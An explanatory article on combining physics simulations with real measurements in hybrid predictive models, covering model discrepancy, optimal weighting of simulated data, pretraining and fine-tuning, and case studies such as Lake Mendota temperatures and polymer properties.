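# Combining Physics Simulations with Real Measurements: When It Improves Prediction and When It Hides Modelling Error

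## What is combined, and what counts as an improvement

A simulator is a computer program that uses equations and parameter values to predict how a physical system will behave. Hydrologists use simulators to predict river flow from rainfall, and materials scientists use them to predict the density of plastics that nobody has made yet. Real records are measurements of the system itself, such as river gauge readings or the weight of a sample, and are usually scarce. A hybrid model is any predictive model that uses both simulator output and real records. Simulated output costs little, so it often replaces measurements that would be too expensive to make. But the simulator's errors carry over into the hybrid model, which can still score well in testing.

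### Where a simulator goes wrong

Building a simulator takes two steps. Scientists write down a mathematical model, usually a set of differential equations, and then replace it with arithmetic that a computer can carry out, for instance by cutting space into cells and time into short steps. The finished program takes inputs x, which describe the situation (today's rain, the speed of the incoming air), and parameters θ, constants such as the permeability of a soil, whose values theory often leaves open. The statistician Tony O'Hagan, O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, writes the link between such a program and a measurement as

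z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where z is the measured value, η(x, θ) is the simulator's output and ε is random measurement error. The remaining term, δ(x), is the model discrepancy: the difference between reality and the simulator at its best parameter values. It depends on x, so the same simulator can be excellent in one set of conditions and poor in another.

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) lists the sources of error in a simulation. Inputs may be wrong, for example because a rain gauge missed half a storm or a parameter was set incorrectly. The simulation may also leave out some of the physics. The polymer simulations used to train the models in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases* (Minami, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) neglect quantum effects and therefore greatly overestimate how much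 heat a polymer can store. The computer solves the equations only approximately, and the code may contain bugs. A finer grid reduces the numerical error but doesn't correct for missing physics. If one run takes days, the modeller also has to estimate what the program would have produced at all the settings nobody tried.

Simulated and real data also differ in ways that have little to do with the equations. In *RealPDEBench*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) paired simulations of flowing water and burning gas with laboratory measurements of the same set-ups. They measured the water flow by filming tiny glass spheres scattered in a water tunnel and lit by a laser. The films contain camera noise, and the incoming flow was never perfectly uniform. The simulations have neither flaw, and they include variables that the cameras could not record. The term "sim-to-real gap" covers all such differences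 in physics, sensors, noise and range of conditions, including model discrepancy.

### Why real records are scarce

Experimental data are scarce in materials science because each value requires someone to synthesise the material, prepare a sample and measure it, and companies then often keep the result confidential. Minami and colleagues had simulated data for about 70,000 polymers, but density measurements for only 607 and thermal conductivity measurements for only 39. Severe machine failures are rare, as Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) point out in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, so engineers have the least data on the events they most want to predict. Some measurements also destroy the object being measured. The National Research Council gives the example of a car maker that has to crash a prototype to get each data point.

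### Ways of combining the two

In pretraining and fine-tuning, a neural network learns first from simulated data and then continues on real records. In co-training it learns from both at the same time, and a mixing weight α sets the share of the training objective that goes to simulated data. *HyperSim* (2026), a robotics paper, writes the objective as

L = α·L(simulated) + (1 − α)·L(real)

so that α = 1 means training on simulation alone and α = 0 means training on real records alone; the best value in between depends on how much data of each kind there is and how far the simulator is from reality. Parameter calibration keeps the simulator and adjusts θ until the output matches the real records, although several different values may match them equally well. A neural network can also work inside a physical model, where it supplies a term that the equations lack, or on top of one, where it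 corrects the output. Finally, a network can learn from simulations to reason backwards, from what an instrument records to a quantity that no instrument can record directly, such as the average density of matter in the universe.

These methods use the simulator very differently. After fine-tuning, the network may retain little of the simulator, whereas a calibrated simulator keeps all its equations. An error in the physics therefore ends up in a different part of the model depending on the method, and finding it requires a different check.

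### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a model reliable may mean that it is accurate on held-out real records, which are measurements not used in training. Most papers report this test. It is fair as long as the model will be used under similar conditions.

They may instead mean that the model states its uncertainty correctly. Coverage is how often a stated interval contains the true value, so a 90 percent interval should contain it nine times in ten. Two forecasts can have the same coverage but differ in accuracy, as a weather example from the National Research Council shows. For daily high temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma, a forecaster who predicts that tomorrow will match today is within ±14°F 90 percent of the time. The National Weather Service is within ±6°F equally often. Both intervals have correct coverage, but the narrower one is far more useful. For this reason, *Learning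 a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026), which supplements small opinion surveys with answers from language models, treats coverage and interval width as separate results.

The third meaning is accuracy under new conditions, such as a bigger flood, a hotter reactor or a material unlike any in the records. A difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to is called distribution shift. Physics should be most valuable here, because its equations can be applied beyond the range of the data, but held-out records also give the least guidance under these conditions.

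An invented example shows how a model can pass the first test and fail the third. It is adapted from a National Research Council case in which a model with gravity but no air resistance predicts the fall of a bowling ball well and that of a basketball badly. Suppose a simulator computes how long a ball takes to fall from height h as t = √(2h/g), and treats g, the acceleration due to gravity, as an unknown parameter. The real ball is light, and air resistance limits its speed to 20 metres per second. An engineer times drops from 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 metres, repeating each until the stopwatch errors average out, and adjusts g to fit the measured times.

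The best fit is g = 8.64 m/s², well below the true 9.81. On held-out drops from 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 metres, the calibrated simulator is off by at most about 0.03 seconds, which nobody would notice if a single stopwatch reading has a typical error of 0.1 seconds. Coverage also looks fine, since an interval of ±0.2 seconds contains roughly 95 percent of new readings in this range. But when the engineer drops the ball from 100 metres, the simulator predicts 4.8 seconds and the ball takes 6.4. The fit lowered g to make up for the missing air resistance, and a lower g imitates air resistance well only between 10 and 20 metres.

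### Better than what?

A hybrid model's score means little until there is something to compare it with. The natural comparison is the real-only baseline, the same kind of model trained on the real records alone. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, make this exact. Fix a learning procedure, train it once on the real data and once on the real and simulated data together, and call the average losses of the two models on the real system L(real only) and L(real + simulated). The improvement is

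Δ = L(real only) − L(real + simulated)

and the simulated data helped if Δ is above zero. If Δ is below zero the result is negative transfer, a loss of accuracy caused by learning from the other source. Tao and colleagues stress that the simulator's output alone cannot in general settle the sign of Δ. Someone has to test on real data.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how large an improvement appears. Hu and colleagues trained networks on simulations only, on real records only, and on simulations followed by real records, then tested them all on the same real measurements. For water flowing past a cylinder, the average relative error was 0.236 with simulations only, 0.111 with real records only and 0.100 with both. Combining the two cut the error by 58 percent relative to the simulation-only networks and by 10 percent relative to the real-only networks. The 10 percent reduction measures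 what the simulator contributed. *RealPDEBench* describes the benefit of pretraining on simulations as consistent, but in a few of its comparisons the network trained on both did slightly worse than the one trained only on real records.

The gain from adding simulated data also depends on how many real records are available. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that simulated traffic conflicts raised a risk-detection score from 0.708 to about 0.835 when real conflicts were few, but added almost nothing when they were plentiful. Simulation alone scored about 0.20, close to chance. A reported gain is therefore incomplete without the number of real records. The gain can also vary with the test conditions. In a robot experiment from *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), adding about 1,500 simulated trajectories to 100 real demonstrations raised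 the success rate from 52 to 86 percent. The largest gains came in conditions that the real demonstrations did not cover, so a test limited to the covered conditions would have understated the benefit of simulation.

A model with no physics in it can also predict better than a physical one. In the falling-ball example, a plain power law fitted to the same six drop times predicts 5.4 seconds for the 100-metre drop. This is still wrong, but it is closer to the true 6.4 seconds than the physical model's 4.8, because the power law's curve could change shape to fit the data, unlike the simulator's.

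Braun and colleagues reviewed 212 studies of machine monitoring and found that every class of method improved predictions over conventional baselines. Physics might also correct other weaknesses of purely data-driven models, such as poor generalisation and lack of interpretability, but the reviewers judged the evidence insufficient for some of these. That is roughly what one would expect, since the field mostly tests whether predictions improve.

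### How many real records is a simulator worth?

A drop in error from 0.111 to 0.100 is hard to weigh against the cost of a laboratory. The equivalent number of real records puts the gain in more useful units. It is the number k of extra real records that the real-only baseline would need in order to match the hybrid model:

E(real only, m + k records) = E(hybrid, m records)

where E is the error on real test data and m is the number of real records in hand. If k = 200 and each measurement costs 1,000 euros, the simulator has saved 200,000 euros of laboratory work.

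The idea has a precedent in research on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) pretrained networks on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on computer code, and asked how much more code a network without pretraining would have needed to do as well. For one small network fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of code, it was about a thousand times as much. This multiplier shrank as the amount of code grew. For small networks with very large amounts of code, pretraining made performance worse, and k became negative.

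Minami and colleagues calculated a related figure for polymer density, an exchange rate between the two kinds of data. They fitted the prediction error to a formula in n, the number of simulated polymers, and m, the number of measured ones:

R(n, m) = (0.0192 + 0.338·n^(−0.265))·m^(−0.239) + 0.0535

At n = 71,068 simulated polymers and m = 601 measured ones, one more simulated polymer lowers R by 1.41 × 10⁻⁸ and one more measured polymer lowers it by 3.13 × 10⁻⁶, so it takes about 221 further simulations to match one further experiment. With 10,000 simulated polymers and the same 601 measured ones, the formula gives about 25. Each added simulation lowers R by less as the database grows, so a figure like 221 is meaningful only when given with both sample sizes.

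An exchange rate of this kind equates measurements and simulations only by their average errors on one type of test. A new measurement can also show that the simulator is wrong about some family of polymers, which another 221 runs of the same simulator can't do because they will contain the same error.

### Hidden modelling error

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, calibrated two simple river models to the same artificial record of daily flow. One model conserves water, while the other was deliberately built to send 15 percent of its water input to a sink that never appears in its output. Hydrologists usually grade such models by Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average flow. The conserving model scored 0.97 and the leaking one 0.93. A widely used guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good,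 so a modeller who looked only at the score would have accepted either model.

A hidden modelling error is a simulator mistake that meets three conditions. First, it has a definite source, such as a missing process, a wrong input or a numerical fault, unlike the ordinary scatter that comes from having few records. Second, after training or calibration with real records, it still distorts the model's parameters, its stated confidence or its predictions for the conditions of intended use. Third, the model still passes the tests applied to it. The falling ball example meets all three conditions, because the simulator omits air resistance, this distorts g and the 100-metre prediction, and testing on the held-out drops does not detect the error.

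The last condition makes the definition relative to a set of tests. If a drop from 100 metres is added to the tests, the error is still there but no longer hidden. A good score therefore cannot rule out a hidden error, and showing that one exists requires evidence from outside the original tests. That evidence may be an independent measurement of a parameter, a count of how often the stated intervals contain the actual value, real records from new conditions, or an artificial experiment in which the researchers created the "reality" and know every hidden value. *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (2026) includes such an experiment. Four versions of a model forecast artificial satellite readings about equally well. In the two versions that used physical equations to turn internal states into observations, the soil moisture values read directly from the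 model had correlations of 0.78 and 0.80 with the true moisture. In the other two, the correlations were 0.20 and −0.26. A separately trained readout recovered the moisture from all four, so the information was present, but the forecast scores did not show that the variable labelled soil moisture in the last two was something else.

Collecting a longer record of the same kind helps only slowly. Li and colleagues identify six quantities that affect how a river basin responds, including precipitation, temperature and the water held in soil and snow. Dividing each into ten levels gives a million possible combinations. Forty years of daily measurements cover 14,610 days, so even if every day had a different combination, the record would include at most 1.5 percent of the possibilities.

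## How much weight simulated data should get

Someone with 20 measurements and 1,000 simulator runs has to decide how much weight to give the runs. If every record counts equally, the simulator supplies 98 percent of the training data, and nearly all of its bias ends up in the model. If the runs count for very little, they barely reduce the error caused by noise in the 20 measurements. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, solved this problem exactly for estimating an average, a simple task, and proposed a formula for more complicated models.

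### Bias against variance

An invented example makes their formulas easier to follow. A lake has thermometers at ten depths, and the aim is to estimate the long-run average temperature at each depth. There are n real records, each a set of d = 10 readings that scatter around their true averages with a variance of 1. A simulator supplies m more records with the same scatter, but around the wrong averages. Its squared bias B is the squared difference between its average and the true one at each depth, summed over the ten depths. The error of an estimate is its expected squared difference from the truth, summed the same way.

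Averaging the real records alone leaves a variance of 1/n at each depth, so the error is d/n, or 0.50 with 20 records. Pooling means averaging all n + m records as if they were alike. The simulated records make up a share m/(n + m) of the total, so the result contains that share of the simulator's bias:

E(pooled) = (m/(n + m))²·B + d/(n + m)

As the number of simulation runs m grows, the second term approaches zero and the first approaches B, so the pooled estimate becomes only as accurate as the simulator.

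The alternative is to average each source separately and then combine the two averages, giving the simulated one the mixing weight α:

E(α) = α²·B + α²·d/m + (1 − α)²·d/n

Raising α reduces the last term, the noise of the real records, and increases the first, the simulator's bias. Pooling is the special case α = m/(n + m). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and its error:

α* = (d/n) / (B + d/m + d/n)

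E(α*) = (d/n) · (B + d/m) / (B + d/m + d/n)

Since B + d/m is the error of using the simulation alone, the best rule is to weight each source in inverse proportion to its own error. With m = 1,000 the formulas give:

| Real records | Squared bias B | Real alone | Simulation alone | Pooled | Best weight α* | Error at α* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
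| 20 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.01 | 1.93 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.21 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.0095 |

With 20 real records and a squared bias of 0.2, pooling cuts the error from 0.50 with real data alone to 0.20. Simulation alone would give 0.21, so the measurements contribute almost nothing to the pooled estimate. The best weight gives a clearly lower error than either pooling or simulation alone. If the squared bias is 2, pooling nearly quadruples the error of real data alone, while giving the same runs a weight of 0.20 reduces it by a fifth. With 1,000 real records and a squared bias of 0.2, pooling gives more than five times the error of real data alone, and even the best weight improves on real data alone by less than 5 percent.

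The error E(α) is a parabola with its minimum at α*, so any simulation weight between zero and 2α* gives a lower error than real data alone. With 20 real records and a squared bias of 0.2, every possible nonzero weight is in that range. With 1,000 records and the same bias, any weight above 0.09 increases the error.

The formula also gives k, the number of real records the simulated data are worth. At the best weight, k = d/(B + d/m), which is about 48 when B is 0.2 and 5 when B is 2. Because k doesn't depend on how many real records there already are, a simulator worth 48 measurements more than triples a collection of 20 but adds little to one of 1,000. More runs barely help, since even infinitely many would raise 48 only to 50. In *Data enriched linear regression*, Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) derived the same kind of ceiling for combining a small, carefully sampled data set with a large and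 possibly biased one. They call the benefit "a small sample phenomenon" and note that the ceiling is optimistic because in practice nobody knows the best weight.

The error of a pooled estimate can fall and then rise as simulated records are added. With 20 real records and a squared bias of 2, the estimate is best with only three simulated records, and with seven it is worse than with none. Experiments show the same U-shape. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026), for example, reports a counting error of 1.069 with real training images only and 0.988 with seven synthetic images per real one. The error stayed nearly flat up to 18 synthetic images per real one, and beyond about 22 it was higher than with no synthetic images.

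Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, found a U-shape when they trained a network to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on 100 real brain scans plus synthetic ones from an image generator. The U became sharper when they deliberately made the synthetic scans less realistic. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), which studies models that retrain repeatedly on their own output, reports that weighting matters most when synthetic records vastly outnumber real ones. The error with the best weight then shrinks towards zero relative to the error with plain pooling.

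### Why unrelated data can help

The formula for E(α*) multiplies d/n by a fraction that is below 1 however large B is, so with the right weight, even a simulation of a different lake would improve the estimate.

Statisticians call this Stein's paradox. It arises because noise moves the average of the real records away from the truth in a random direction. On average, this increases its squared distance from any fixed point, such as the temperature profile of the other lake, by d/n. The measured average is therefore typically a little too far from that point, and pulling it back slightly corrects for this.

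When the fixed point is far away, the estimate must be pulled only very slightly toward it. If the other lake has a squared bias of 200, the best weight is 0.0025, which reduces the error from 0.500 to 0.499. A weight of 0.01 increases the error to 0.51. So unrelated data are guaranteed not to hurt only if we know how unrelated they are.

Remarkably, with three or more quantities to estimate, the data can supply a good enough weight. One version of the recipe, which Chen and colleagues give for regression, becomes in the lake example

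α = (d − 2) / (n·D²)

where D² is the squared distance between the real average and the simulated one. If the two disagree strongly, the weight shrinks. At a squared bias of 2, D² averages 2.51, which gives a weight of 0.16 where the ideal is 0.20. The resulting estimate has a lower expected error than the real average for every possible value of the bias.

Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that this promise covers the total error over all ten depths, not the error at each depth. Suppose the simulator is exactly right at nine depths and its whole squared bias of 2 is at the tenth, near the lake bed. The best single weight is still 0.20, and the total error still falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The error drops from 0.050 to 0.032 at each of the nine good depths, but more than doubles to 0.11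 at the tenth. Anyone who reports only the total error would show a real improvement but hide the modelling error near the lake bed.

If the bias at each depth were known, using a separate weight for each depth would reduce the total to about 0.06. But estimating each bias from the readings at that depth alone is a one-dimensional problem, and Stein's guarantee does not hold in one dimension.

If pulling an estimate towards almost anything helps a little, as the paradox suggests, a small improvement over the real-only baseline doesn't prove that the simulator added knowledge of the physics. Jain and colleagues ran an artificial regression test in which the surrogate data, their term for data from the cheaper source, followed coefficients at right angles to the true ones. Adding these data still lowered the error. But they had set the usual penalty on large coefficients close to zero, so the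 surrogate data took the place of that penalty. The penalty normally pulls the coefficients towards zero, which was closer to the truth (a squared distance of 1) than the surrogate coefficients were (2). A fair real-only baseline should therefore include a penalty too.

### A formula for more complicated models

A neural network has no simple expression for its error like the one for an average. Jain and colleagues propose an approximate scaling law with the same structure:

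E(α) − E(min) ≈ α²·S(∞) + [α²·(S(m) − S(∞))^(1/β) + (1 − α)²·R(n)^(1/β)]^β

Here E(min) is the lowest error any model could reach. R(n) is the error above that minimum after training on n real records alone, and S(m) is the same quantity after training on m surrogate records alone, still tested on real data. S(∞) is the value of S(m) with unlimited surrogate data, so it corresponds to the squared bias. A model's excess error falls in proportion to n^(−β), so a larger β means faster learning. When β = 1, the law becomes the formula for the lake.

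Many networks learn more slowly than that, which reduces the benefit of mixing. When Jain and colleagues trained a small network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the fitted β was 0.37. At that value, doubling the number of real reviews removes only 23 percent of the excess error, compared with half at β = 1. With equal weights and plentiful surrogate data, the real data's contribution to the error falls to about 60 percent of R(n), compared with 25 percent for the lake.

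Fitting the law requires two sets of training runs, one on real data alone and one on surrogate data alone. Fitting a curve of the form A + C·n^(−β) to the errors from several amounts of real data gives E(min), β and R(n). A similar curve fitted to the errors from surrogate data gives S(m) and its floor S(∞). The formula then predicts the error for any n, m and α, so a user can choose the weight and judge whether more surrogate data would be worth generating. The polymer formula of Minami and colleagues describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning and has no α.

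Jain and colleagues compared the predictions with actual training on mixtures. Besides artificial data, they used:

- film reviews from one website, with film reviews from another site or book reviews as the surrogate data;
- photographs in ten categories, with photographs from a collection that shares none of those categories;
- gene activity and disease progression in 3,580 female cancer patients, with 3,640 male patients as the surrogate data.

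The law matched the measured errors well for most combinations of n, m and α. Well-weighted mixtures had lower error than training on either source alone, and their error kept falling as surrogate data were added. Unweighted training sometimes got worse. How similar the surrogate data seemed to the real data was a poor guide to how useful they were. With a logistic regression model, the fitted floor S(∞) was 0.148 for the other site's film reviews and 0.101 for the book reviews, so the book reviews were the better substitute.

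None of these surrogate data came from a physics simulator, so the results are only limited evidence about hybrid models. The photograph experiment has a further weakness because its surrogate photographs had no usable labels, and the researchers labelled them with a network trained on 10,000 of the real photographs. Those labels added information from real data to the surrogate set, and a simulator's output contains no such information unless someone has calibrated the simulator.

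The law also assumes that both sources share one learning exponent, although the fitted exponents often differed somewhat. S(∞) is an average over the test data, so it can't show under which conditions a simulator's discrepancy is large.

Bjørkøy, Engmark and colleagues (2023) come closer to the physical case in *Regularization when modeling with biased simulation data as a prior*. They analyse models that are linear in their parameters and fitted jointly to measurements and the output of a biased simulator, and prove that some small weight on the simulation always lowers the expected error. With a single parameter, the error has one minimum, as in the lake example.

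With several parameters, the prediction error may have more than one minimum as the weight on simulated data changes, and at some weights it can exceed both the error from real data alone and the error from a fit dominated by the simulation. This happens because the simulated data may determine some combinations of parameters well and others poorly, so the bias need not grow steadily with the weight. The numerical tests used random matrices, not an industrial plant. Multiple minima became rarer as the number of measurements increased, so they are most likely when measurements are few, which is also when hybrid models are most attractive.

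### Choosing the weight with real data

People usually choose α by validation. They train with several weights and keep the one that performs best on held-out real records. Jain and colleagues prove that this comes close to the best achievable error for one type of regression when the data sets are large, and it also worked in their experiments. For the film reviews, the validation set held 10,000 real reviews.

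Validation is less reliable for a project with only 20 records. Suppose the lake scientist trains on 15 records and validates on five, and the simulator's squared bias is 2. The best weight for 15 records is 0.25, which lowers the true error by 0.17 on average compared with using no simulation. But noise in the five validation records gives the measured difference a standard deviation of about 0.36, so validation would wrongly favour real data alone roughly one time in three. Reducing that standard deviation to half the gain would take about 95 validation records. Someone with that many could train on most of them and would need the simulator much less.

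Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, uses the records more efficiently but gives the simulator too much weight. In five-fold cross-validation, each trial model trains on only 80 percent of the real records, and the best weight for simulated data is higher when there are fewer real records. Chen and colleagues ran simulations that estimated a single average from 100 good records and 1,000 possibly biased ones. Among the methods that chose the weight from the data, five-fold cross-validation had the second-highest maximum error, after a method that pooled all the records unless a statistical test detected a bias.

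Inserting the observed difference between the two averages directly into the formula for α* gave the lowest maximum error. But no method beat the real data alone at every level of bias, and Stein proved in 1956 that none can when there is only one quantity to estimate.

Oberst and colleagues point out that the natural estimate of the bias, the difference between the simulated and real averages, is at least as noisy as the real average when the two are independent. If there are too few real records to estimate the quantity, there are therefore also too few to estimate the bias. In one of their examples, using the observed difference in the weighting formula helped as long as the bias was below about two standard errors of the real average.

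For most methods, the harm peaked when the bias was three to five standard errors, which was large enough to matter but still hard to detect. Larger biases were easier to detect from the data, and the weight on the simulated data fell towards zero. With known variances and independent sources, the formula's expected squared error never exceeds 2.25 times that of real data alone, while plain pooling has no such limit.

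Estimating α* from a theoretical formula can also go badly wrong because of how the data are scaled. When Shidani and colleagues applied their formula to brain scans, it gave about 1.96 synthetic scans per real one, close to the ratio of 2 that had worked best. After they rescaled the pixel values to unit variance, a routine step, it gave 0.12.

More validation records reduce noise, but they don't help if they leave out the conditions that matter. The earlier simulator, which is right at nine depths and wrong at the tenth, could be validated on thousands of records from a cheaper buoy without the lowest thermometer. The simulator is perfect at the nine depths these records cover, so validation would give a weight of 0.98. The validation error would fall from 0.45 to 0.009, but the error at the tenth depth would rise from 0.05 to 1.92. The total error would be 1.93, the same as for blind pooling.

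Validation can also give the simulator too little weight. The simulator may be most useful where real records are missing, as in the robot experiment in *Getting Out and Getting Back*. The best weight then depends on how much the simulated and real data each differ from the conditions of use, and validation data from other conditions don't measure either difference.

When validation is unreliable, it helps to ask how much bias a proposed weight could tolerate. In the lake model, the combination beats real data alone as long as

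B < (d/n)·(2 − α)/α − d/m

With 20 real records and 1,000 runs, a weight of 0.98 is safe up to a squared bias of 0.51, a weight of 0.70 up to 0.92, and a weight of 0.20 up to 4.5. A cautious modeller can choose a lower weight, giving up some of the possible gain to tolerate much more bias. The calculation still needs a plausible upper limit for B, and running the simulator many times with varied inputs won't provide one. Bjørkøy and colleagues warn that such tests never reveal modelling errors. In the lake example, comparing the simulator with the average of the 20 training records at each depth would have exposed the error that the validation score missed. At the tenth depth, that average is accurate to about 0.22 degrees, while the simulator is off by 1.4.

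## Pretraining on simulations and fine-tuning on measurements

Pretraining on simulations and then fine-tuning on measurements involves no explicit weight for mixing the two. How much the network retains from the simulations depends on the number and size of the fine-tuning steps and on which parts of the network they can change.

### What each stage changes

A neural network computes its predictions from inputs x and many adjustable numbers w, called weights. The first stage of training adjusts the weights to bring the predictions as close as possible to the simulator's output. Because simulated data are plentiful, the network can learn relationships that a handful of measurements could not establish, such as how long a lake takes to respond to a warm week. It learns the simulator's errors equally well, because nothing in the simulated data distinguishes them from correct results.

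The second stage starts from these weights instead of random ones and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the real records:

w(new) = w(old) − η·(gradient of the real error at w(old))

The error rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, and the learning rate η sets the length of each step. Modellers often also freeze part of the network. *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2018), an early application to laser fusion, describes the method as freezing many of the network's layers and retraining the others on a small set of expensive data.

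For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, the effect of fine-tuning can be worked out exactly. If the error is half the mean squared difference, each weight after t steps is

w = s·w(sim) + (1 − s)·w(real), with s = (1 − ηλ)^t

Here w(sim) is the value learned from the simulator, w(real) is the value the real records alone would give, and λ is the average squared deviation of the corresponding input from its normal level in the real records. The share s works like the mixing weight for the lake averages, except that each input has its own. If an input varies a lot in the real records, s shrinks quickly and the simulator's value disappears. For an input that never departs from its normal level, λ is zero and fine-tuning leaves the simulator's value unchanged, however long it runs.

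In an invented example, a model predicts the surface temperature of a lake from air temperature and wind, both in standard units above or below normal. In the simulator, one unit of air temperature warms the water by 0.5°C and one unit of wind cools it by 0.1°C. In the real lake, the warming is 0.8°C and the cooling is 0.5°C. The real records come from a calm summer in which air temperature typically varied by one unit and wind by only 0.1. With η = 0.1 and 50 steps, s is 0.005 for air temperature and 0.95 for wind. Ignoring noise, fine-tuning corrects the air effect to 0.80 but moves the wind effect only from 0.10 to 0.12. On other days from the same summer, the remaining error is about 0.04°C, too small for an ordinary test to detect. On a day with two units of wind, it is 0.76°C.

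Longer training wouldn't help. With 20 records and measurement noise of 1°C, the wind effect estimated from the records alone has a standard error of about 2.2°C per unit, while the simulator's value is wrong by only 0.4°C per unit. Stopping early is therefore better on average, even though it preserves the simulator's error.

A neural network uses the same weights to make predictions under many conditions, so a correction learned from one group of measurements also changes its predictions under others. This may extend a good correction to unmeasured conditions or spoil predictions that were already right.

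### Lake Mendota

*Physics Guided RNNs for Modeling Dynamical Systems* (Jia, Willard and colleagues, 2018) tried the method on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, using a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one day to the next. *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Jia, Willard and colleagues, 2020) extended the tests. The lake is 25 metres deep and unusually well measured, with 13,158 temperature readings from various depths between 1980 and 2014. The researchers trained on up to 8,037 of these and tested on the other 5,121, which came from a separate period, November 1991 to May 2003. They could imitate an ordinary lake by randomly discarding most of the training readings, since fewer than 1 percent of the lakes studied by the US Geological Survey have temperature observations from 100 or more days.

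The simulator was the General Lake Model, which computes how sunlight, mixing and heat loss change the temperature at each depth. With default parameters, its root-mean-square error on Mendota was 2.95°C. The researchers pretrained networks on this uncalibrated output and on deliberately wrong lake simulations. The table gives errors in °C on the same test readings. All the networks were penalized during training for violating energy conservation, so even the baseline trained only on real measurements includes some physics.

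| Real readings | Simulator, calibrated on them | Network, real readings only | Pretrained, default simulator | Pretrained, martini-glass shape | Pretrained, Florida weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 (uncalibrated) | – | 2.46 | 5.34 | 9.11 |
| 16 | 2.62 | 4.11 | 2.06 | 3.03 | 2.60 |
| about 160 | 2.42 | 2.15 | 1.59 | 2.22 | 1.76 |
| about 1,600 | 2.32 | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| 8,037 | 1.84 | 1.47 | 1.38 | 1.46 | 1.39 |

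With 16 readings, pretraining on the default simulator halved the error. By interpolation on a logarithmic scale, a network without pretraining would have needed about 220 readings to do as well, so the simulations were worth roughly 200 readings. The same calculation gives nearly 1,000 at 160 readings and more than 6,400 at 1,600. The reduction in error shrank from 2.05°C to 0.09°C, however, so the simulations weren't becoming more useful. The network without pretraining had almost stopped improving by then and would have needed thousands more readings to match even a small gain.

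Before any training on real measurements, the pretrained network had an error of 2.46°C, compared with 2.95°C for the simulator it learned from. That simulator, the General Lake Model, represents water as layers that split and merge, which creates spurious temperature changes at depth. The network was too simple to reproduce these changes, so it predicted smoother temperatures, which happened to be closer to the true ones. At nine metres, the simulator had an error of 5.33°C, while a network trained to copy it at that depth had an error of 4.75°C.

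The hybrid model's apparent advantage also depends on how well the simulator it is compared with has been calibrated. In the 2018 paper, a network trained on about 160 real readings without pretraining had an error of 2.16°C, slightly lower than the 2.25°C of the simulator calibrated on all 8,037 readings. In the 2020 paper, the fully calibrated simulator reached 1.84°C and the network without pretraining no longer beat it, but the pretrained network still did with 160 readings.

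The default simulations covered every day from 1980 to 2014, so pretraining included the actual weather of the test years, which a forecaster wouldn't have, though not the measured water temperatures. The Florida experiment suggests that this wasn't the main source of the gain. When the simulator ran on Florida weather, the network still reached an error of 1.76°C with 160 readings from Mendota, against 2.15°C without pretraining.

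The Florida network started much worse than the one pretrained on a lake shaped like a martini glass, but overtook it after 16 readings. With 160 readings, pretraining on the martini-glass simulations gave no improvement over using real readings alone. This is probably because Florida weather changes the range of the inputs but leaves the physics of the lake much the same, whereas a wrong shape changes how the water at each depth responds to weather. The error before fine-tuning was therefore a poor guide to how useful the simulations were. Pretraining on a barrel-shaped lake, which was also wrong but less extreme, worked as well after 16 readings as pretraining on the default simulator.

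The improvement was also uneven. Even when fine-tuned on all the readings, the pretrained network was less accurate than the calibrated simulator in the top six metres and in winter. It was more accurate overall because it did much better in deeper water and in summer and autumn, when the lake separates into warm and cold layers that the simulator models poorly. Jia and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy near the surface to fitting one network to all depths at once.

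Most lakes have no readings to fine-tune on. In *Predicting Water Temperature Dynamics of Unmonitored Lakes with Meta Transfer Learning*, Willard, Read and colleagues (2020) instead used networks fine-tuned on other lakes. They pretrained and fine-tuned one network for each of 145 well-monitored lakes and tried each network on the other 144. They used the results to train a second model that predicts, from the characteristics of two lakes, how well a network from one would work on the other. They then tested the method on 305 lakes whose readings they had set aside.

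The median error was 2.52°C for the uncalibrated simulator, 2.43°C for a simulator calibrated to another lake, 2.16°C for a network transferred from another lake and 1.88°C for the average of nine such networks. The difference in maximum depth between the lakes best predicted how well a network would transfer. This fits the martini-glass result, because depth strongly affects how a lake forms layers. Measurements from one place can therefore help correct a simulator for a place that has none, provided that the two are similar in the features that matter, such as depth.

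### How far more simulations help

In the lake studies the number of real readings varied and the simulations stayed the same. Minami and colleagues varied the simulations. They pretrained networks on between 100 and about 70,000 simulated polymers, fine-tuned them on 80 percent of the measured ones and tested on the rest, repeating this 500 times at each size. For all four properties they studied, pretraining on the full database clearly beat training on measurements alone. With a fixed number of measurements, the error roughly followed a power law:

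E(n) = D·n^(−a) + C

The exponent a describes how quickly the error falls as the number of simulated polymers n grows. The floor C, which Minami and colleagues call the transfer gap, is the error that would remain with unlimited simulations.

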